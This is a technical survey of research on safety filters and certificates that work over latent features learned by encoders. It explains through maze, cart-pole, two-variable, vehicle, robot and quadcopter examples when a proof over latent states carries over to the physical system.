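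All of these filters used a conformal threshold that lets through about 2% of dangerous pushes. The filter on the planner's latent state refused 30% of safe pushes, and the one with a separate encoder refused 16%. The 2% is an average over all hazards, including collisions with walls, which a filter can predict from the ball's position and speed. Among hazards caused by the block, the filter on the planner's latent state let through 15% and the one with a separate encoder let through 3%, even though both met the same overall guarantee.

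Mootz and colleagues also measure how cautious a filter must be when it uses a given latent state. They group similar latent states and pushes into cells and calculate the share of safe pushes that fall in the same cell as a dangerous one. A filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all of these safe pushes to avoid accepting any dangerous push in the data. The share was 96–97% for the planner's latent state and 44–46% for the separate encoder. Calculating it takes only labelled recordings, while computing the margin in the theorem on when a latent certificate transfers to the physical system requires the true state.

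With the separate encoder, the ball also reached 72% of reachable goals, as many as without a filter, compared with 39% when the filter used the planner's latent state. Collisions with the block fell from 11% of runs to 1%. Collisions with walls fell from 37% to 6%, though the more restrictive filter reduced them to 1%.

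## Cart and pole: when a proof over latent features carries over to the physical system

Every encoder that shrinks its input drops some information. The maze encoder dropped a visible block, and some robot-arm filters failed because their latent state did not reveal the temperature of the wax or the contents of a bottle. But much of what an encoder drops is irrelevant to safety. *Latent Safety Filters*, by Mootz, Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, works out what an encoder can drop while a proof over its latent features still holds for the physical system.

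The main test system is a standard control problem in which a cart moves along a track and has to keep a hinged pole upright. Four numbers describe the physical state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed. The track extends 2 m to either side of the centre, and the system is safe as long as the cart stays on it.

### Two carts with the same latent history

Suppose the encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rotation speed. A controller can balance the pole using these two numbers because, without friction, the pole's motion depends on them and the force on the cart, but not on the cart's position or speed.

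Two simulated runs began with the pole leaning 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre and ran off the track after 9.0 seconds. In the other, it started 1.5 m from the centre at 0.5 m/s and ran off the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. The latent features were identical in both runs at every moment, so the controller applied the same forces.

### Fibers and certificates

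With the pole-only encoder, each fiber (a set of physical states with the same latent features) contains all states that share a particular pole angle and rotation speed, whatever the cart's position and speed.

Let h(x) measure the true safety of a physical state x, with negative values for unsafe states. For a cart at position p, the researchers use h = 1 − |p|/2, which is 1 at the centre of the track and 0 at either end. A certificate is a function φ of the latent features E(x) that never overstates true safety:

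φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every state x that the system can reach.

If φ is zero or more, the system is therefore safe. But φ has only one value for the whole fiber, so it can't exceed the safety of the least safe reachable state on that fiber. If the cart could be up to 1.8 m from the centre, φ could be at most 0.1, even when the cart is at the centre. If the cart could be any distance away, no value of φ would be low enough.

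### A hidden variable that grows without limit

The researchers prove that such a failure is possible with a system that has only two variables:

dx₁/dt = u + cx₂

dx₂/dt = bx₁ − ax₂

The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so the only latent feature is z = x₁. True safety is measured by h = 1 − x₁ − ℓx₂, where ℓ is positive, so a large x₂ is dangerous. If c is zero, x₂ has no effect on x₁, and the latent model dz/dt = u is exact. If a is negative, x₂ grows by itself.

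Take a = −1 and ℓ = 0.5, with x₁ and the input u both zero. If x₂ starts at exactly 0, it stays there and the system is always safe. If it starts at 0.01, it grows exponentially:

| Time | Hidden variable x₂ | True safety h | Latent feature z | Latent barrier 1 − z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.01 | 0.995 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 s | 1.48 | 0.26 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 s | 4.03 | −1.02 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 s | 220 | −109 | 0 | 1 |

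The latent barrier 1 − z always indicates safety, and no other function of z would do better. Any function of z has a single value at z = 0, and true safety eventually falls below that value, so this system has no certificate.

A runtime monitor that reads only the latent features and the inputs can't detect the failure either. It receives the same data from the safe run and the unsafe one, so it must raise an alarm in both or in neither, even if it stores the whole history. Comparing the latent model's predictions with the observed features doesn't help, because the model is exact in both runs. To detect the failure, designers have to change what the encoder keeps or give the monitor another source of information.

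### Why the result needs all three conditions

The impossibility result holds only if the hidden variable is invisible in the latent features, unstable, and able to reduce true safety without limit.

If c is not zero, x₂ affects the motion of x₁, so a monitor can calculate x₂ as (dz/dt − u)/c. This works poorly when c is small. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the measured value of dz/dt becomes an error of 10 in x₂.

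If a is positive and x₁ stays bounded, x₂ stays within a bounded range. A certificate must then account for the worst value in that range, which requires a finite safety margin.

If the harm from x₂ levels off, a certificate can exist even though x₂ is invisible and unstable. The researchers replace ℓx₂ with ℓ tanh(x₂), which never exceeds ℓ. With ℓ = 0.5, true safety is at least 0.5 − x₁, so the system is safe whenever z is at most 0.5.

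Learned encoders may not hide a variable completely. When Mootz and colleagues moved only the block in the maze, the planner's latent state typically changed by about an 80,000th of the distance between unrelated scenes, too little to alter the filter's decision. It is not yet known how much time and sensor precision it takes to recover a hidden variable from such a small change.

A safety filter can also cause instability. While it enforces its safety constraint, its commands can make other parts of the state grow, whereas x₂ in the two-variable system grows even with no input. *When are safety filters safe?* (2025) gives conditions under which the full state stays bounded while the filter enforces its constraint.

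### A margin for model error and a margin for fibers

*Latent Safety Filters* gives a lower bound on true safety when the harm on each fiber is limited. The proof starts with a latent barrier φ and a controller that, in the latent model, keeps the rate of change of φ at or above −αφ, so φ may fall quickly while it is large but must stop falling when it reaches zero.

The real features do not follow the latent model exactly. Suppose their rate of change differs from the model's by at most γ, and φ changes by at most L per unit of distance in latent space. Then, in the real system,

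dφ/dt ≥ −αφ − Lγ.

The right-hand side is zero when φ = −Lγ/α, so φ can fall slightly below zero, but no lower than this value. The model-error margin is therefore σ = Lγ/α. Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025) had already proved this part in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*.

The second margin allows for differences between states on the same fiber. The designer picks a reference state on each fiber and makes sure that φ does not exceed its true safety. The fiber defect D is the largest amount by which another reachable state on that fiber can be less safe than the reference. If D̄ is the largest defect on any reachable fiber, then

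h ≥ φ − D ≥ −(σ + D̄).

The final bound is negative, so it does not yet guarantee safety. To guarantee it, the designer has to subtract the margins from the barrier, so that the filter enforces φ − (σ + D̄) instead of φ. For the cart, a total margin of 0.4 would shrink the permitted range from 2 m on either side of the centre to about 1.2 m. The designer must also check that the controller can enforce the stricter barrier.

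### How the guarantee shrinks as stability falls

The researchers illustrate the fiber defect with the two-variable system, setting b = 1, c = 0 and ℓ = 0.5 and applying no input. The visible variable x₁ stays at 0.5, so the latent barrier 1 − z is also 0.5. The hidden variable x₂ starts between −0.5 and 0.8.

With a = 0.8, x₂ moves towards 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, so its highest possible value is the 0.8 at which it may start. If the reference state has x₂ = 0, the fiber defect is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The latent model is exact, so there is no model-error margin, and true safety is at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The same calculation for other values of a gives:

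| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Latent barrier | Fiber defect | Lower bound on true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
| 0 or less | none | 0.5 | infinite | none |

The latent barrier is the same in every row, although the system can become unsafe once a falls below 0.5.

This example is simple enough that the defect can be calculated exactly. For more complicated systems, the paper proves a general bound that depends on how far the hidden variables can start from zero, how strongly the visible ones push them and how quickly they settle. With a = 0.8, the system is safe, but the general bound on the defect is 1.425, which is more than three times the true value and too large to prove safety.

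### A test for linear systems

For a linear system, dx/dt = Ax + Bu with features z = Cx, designers can check whether a certificate is possible before they train a controller or a barrier. The test assumes that true safety is also a linear function of the state, apart from a constant:

1. Find the hidden directions. These are the directions d for which Cd, CAd, CA²d and so on are all zero, so that shifting the state along d changes neither the current features nor any later ones.
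2. Separate the hidden directions that shrink over time from those that grow.
3. Check whether true safety changes along any growing direction. If it doesn't, the system is "safety-detectable".

If the system passes and the visible part of its state stays bounded, the fiber defect is finite, so every latent barrier that meets the theorem's other conditions carries over with a finite margin. If the system fails and the starting states meet mild conditions, no continuous certificate exists. The proof takes an ordinary run and shifts its starting state slightly in both directions along d. All three runs produce the same features, but safety falls without limit in at least one of the shifted runs.

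In the two-variable system, Cd = 0 and CAd = c for a shift in x₂. The system therefore fails the test only if c is zero, a is negative and ℓ is not zero. The test is inconclusive when a = 0, where the hidden variable neither shrinks nor grows by itself. The pole-only cart is also borderline, because a cart keeps its speed when nothing pushes it. It still leaves the track eventually, so the researchers proved directly from its fibers that it has no certificate.

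Control engineers often require the stronger property of detectability, which means that every hidden direction shrinks, whether or not it affects safety. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that a controller that receives only latent features can stabilise a linear system if and only if the system is detectable through the encoder. The result assumes that the full measurements and controls are enough to stabilise the system.

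They also show that a common way of training world models does not ensure detectability. The training rewards accurate prediction of the next latent state and penalises features that bunch together. If the stable variables evolve independently of the unstable ones, an encoder can achieve the best possible training score while dropping every unstable variable, because it can still predict the stable ones perfectly and spread them out as required.

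They fix this by also training the model to reconstruct the sequence of actions from the first and last latent states. They prove that if the reconstruction is exact and the actions are varied enough, the encoder must keep every direction that the actions can reach within that sequence. In a simplified cart-pole simulation, a controller based on ordinary training failed to stabilise the system, while one based on the new training succeeded.

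The planner's encoder in the maze was trained with this method, but its latent features still left out the block. This is consistent with the theorem, because pushing the ball does not move the block.

### Sixty learned encoders

*Latent Safety Filters* also tests whether the two margins can be estimated for learned encoders. The researchers trained 60 small networks that reduce the cart-pole's four state variables to two latent features. Half were also trained to make the cart's position easy to read from the features. The two groups imitated an expert controller equally well.

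One of the plain encoders let the cart run off the track. Its latent barrier still read 0.26 when the cart reached the end. The researchers excluded it and compared the margins of the others, with α set to 4:

| | Plain encoders | Trained to keep cart position |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in reading cart position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average model error γ | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Average model-error margin | 0.195 | 0.345 |
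| Median fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable estimated bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A bound is usable if the two margins add up to less than the latent barrier's highest value, which is 1 minus a correction for overstated safety. For a typical plain encoder, the margins add up to about 0.998, which leaves almost no room below 1 even before the correction. For a typical encoder trained to keep the cart's position in its latent features, they add up to about 0.377, which leaves a safe range of up to 1.2 m on either side of the centre before the correction.

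Model error did not separate the two groups, and was slightly higher on average for the encoders with usable bounds. The two groups' fiber defects did not overlap. A designer who chose an encoder by its prediction accuracy could therefore easily choose one for which this method can't prove anything.

Changing α affects only the model-error margin. Of the 30 encoders trained to keep the cart's position, 3 had a usable bound at α = 1, 19 at α = 2, 29 at α = 4 and all 30 at α = 8. None of the plain encoders had a usable bound at any of these values.

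All 59 remaining controllers kept the cart on the track in the tests, so these results concern what can be proved rather than how safely the carts drove. The results are also estimates from sampled runs, so the 29 usable bounds are not proofs. To estimate the fiber defect, the researchers compared visited states with nearly identical features and searched along the fibers for less safe states. They used the larger of the two estimates, which can still be too high or too low. They did not build a filter that enforces the stricter barrier.

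The encoders also had an easier task than those in robots with cameras. They received the physical state instead of images, and their training used true rates of change and an expert that used the full state. The theory does not yet cover encoders with memory, which many world models use.

In the maze, Mootz and colleagues measured overlap instead of the fiber defect. With only safe and unsafe labels, the defect would be uninformative because it equals 1 whenever any fiber contains both a safe and an unsafe state. But overlap depends on how finely the latent states are grouped. For the separate safety encoder, overlap fell from about 53% with 50 groups to 37% with 200, so comparisons between encoders are fair only when they use the same number of groups.

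### Ruling out every latent value that could be unsafe

Lutkus and colleagues handle fibers without measuring a defect by defining a latent value as safe only if no unsafe physical state maps to it. They require the barrier to stay within the set of safe latent values, with a margin for model error. In the two-variable system with the unstable hidden variable, every fiber contains an unsafe state, so the safe set is empty and their theorem gives no guarantee.

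The method works well when the encoder keeps exactly what safety depends on. In one example, a controlled vehicle must stay at least 4.5 m from another. Six numbers describe the two vehicles' positions and headings, and a hand-chosen encoder keeps only the relative position and the controlled vehicle's heading. All states on a fiber have the same distance between the vehicles, so the fiber defect is zero. An unknown disturbance can change their relative velocity by up to 1 m/s, and α is 2, so the model-error margin is 1/2 = 0.5 m. The filter must therefore keep the vehicles 5 m apart, and it maintained the required distance in a simulation against the worst disturbance.

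Another experiment used a learned encoder to balance a pole on a cart. Progress was measured with a Lyapunov function, whose value should fall as the system approaches its target. The estimated model error was only 0.0183 per time step, but the bound multiplies this error by about 170, so the theorem guarantees only that the function falls to 3.13 from a starting value of up to 6.71.

Even a value of zero would not prove that the cart and pole had reached the target, because other physical states have the same latent features as the target. They did reach it in the simulations. The researchers checked the theorem's conditions only on a grid of points, so this example is an illustration rather than a rigorous proof.

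### Mapping goals and obstacles into latent space

A proof over latent features also requires the locations of obstacles and goals in latent space. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier to identify them. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) instead restrict the encoder so that they can calculate these locations. Each of their encoder's outputs is a convex function of the input, and further restrictions ensure that every fiber is a single connected piece.

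The method maps obstacles and goals into latent space conservatively. For an obstacle, it samples points, encodes them, draws the convex hull around the results and widens it by a calculated margin. With a chosen confidence, the widened region contains every latent value that the obstacle can produce. For a goal, the method keeps only latent values that no state outside the goal can produce.

Fibers also make the next latent state uncertain. In one of the paper's examples, x becomes x + y and y becomes 0.1x − y at each step, while the encoder keeps only z = x + y. The next value of z is 1.1x. If z is 1, the next value is 1.1 when x = 1 and y = 0, but 0 when x = 0 and y = 1. The method therefore predicts a set of possible next values. It then divides the latent space into cells and counts a cell as verified only if every possible path from it reaches the goal without touching an obstacle.

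The largest test was a simulated robot that avoids obstacles on its way to a goal. The encoder reduces the robot's state from 26 numbers, two for position and 24 for laser distance readings, to two. The method verified about 48% of the latent space on average, and building the model of cells and transitions took about 1.7 hours. Near one obstacle, a safe run and an unsafe run began in the same cell. Such a cell cannot be verified, because a proof for it would also cover the unsafe run.

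The formula for the widening margin seems to give too small a margin for regions with many dimensions. Suppose a region is a 26-dimensional ball of radius 1, and the encoder keeps two of the coordinates. The encoded region is a disc of radius 1, but 500,000 uniform samples typically reach only about 0.8 from its centre, because the two kept coordinates are rarely large in such a ball. The margin would need to be about 0.2, but the formula gives less than 0.001. This may matter less in the robot test, where Reed and colleagues used known relations between the state variables to sample points.

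The guarantee also assumes that the learned motion model's error bounds hold. These bounds rely on smooth motion, but laser readings jump at the edges of obstacles. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that their prediction sets are wide enough to cover the jumps. The verified 48% is a share of the latent space, which may not match the share of physical states from which the robot is safe.

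### Checking every state that the sensors allow

The methods above evaluate a certificate at one latent point, as if the encoder's input were exact. In *From Points to Sets*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) instead start with a set of physical states that allows for sensor error. They compute a latent region guaranteed to contain the encoding of every state in the set, then take the certificate's lowest value in that region.

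In the test, a simulated quadcopter had to carry a load on a 0.8 m rod through a gate 1.2 m square. The encoder reduces 16 state variables to eight features, and three certificates cover vertical clearance, sideways clearance and the energy of the swinging load. The method got the quadcopter and its load through the gate in all five scenarios. A controller that checked only the estimated state succeeded in one scenario, and another that subtracted a fixed margin of 0.031 succeeded in two.

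The fixed margin failed because the effect of sensor error varies. On average, this error lowers the vertical certificate by 0.070 but the energy certificate by only 0.006. If the vertical certificate is 0.05 at the estimated state, subtracting the fixed margin leaves 0.019, which still counts as safe. But the worst case is −0.02, so the new method intervenes. In 4.1% of all checks across the five scenarios, the estimated state looked safe although the region contained an unsafe value.

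These results do not formally guarantee the quadcopter's safety. Wu and colleagues try to carry the result over to the physical system using the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues, but their latent model's error is so large that the remaining margins are negative for all three certificates. They therefore present the improvement as an experimental result.

Better sensors would shrink the set of states this method has to check, but not the encoder's fibers. The pole-only encoder would discard even a perfect measurement of the cart's position, and the cart could still run off the track.
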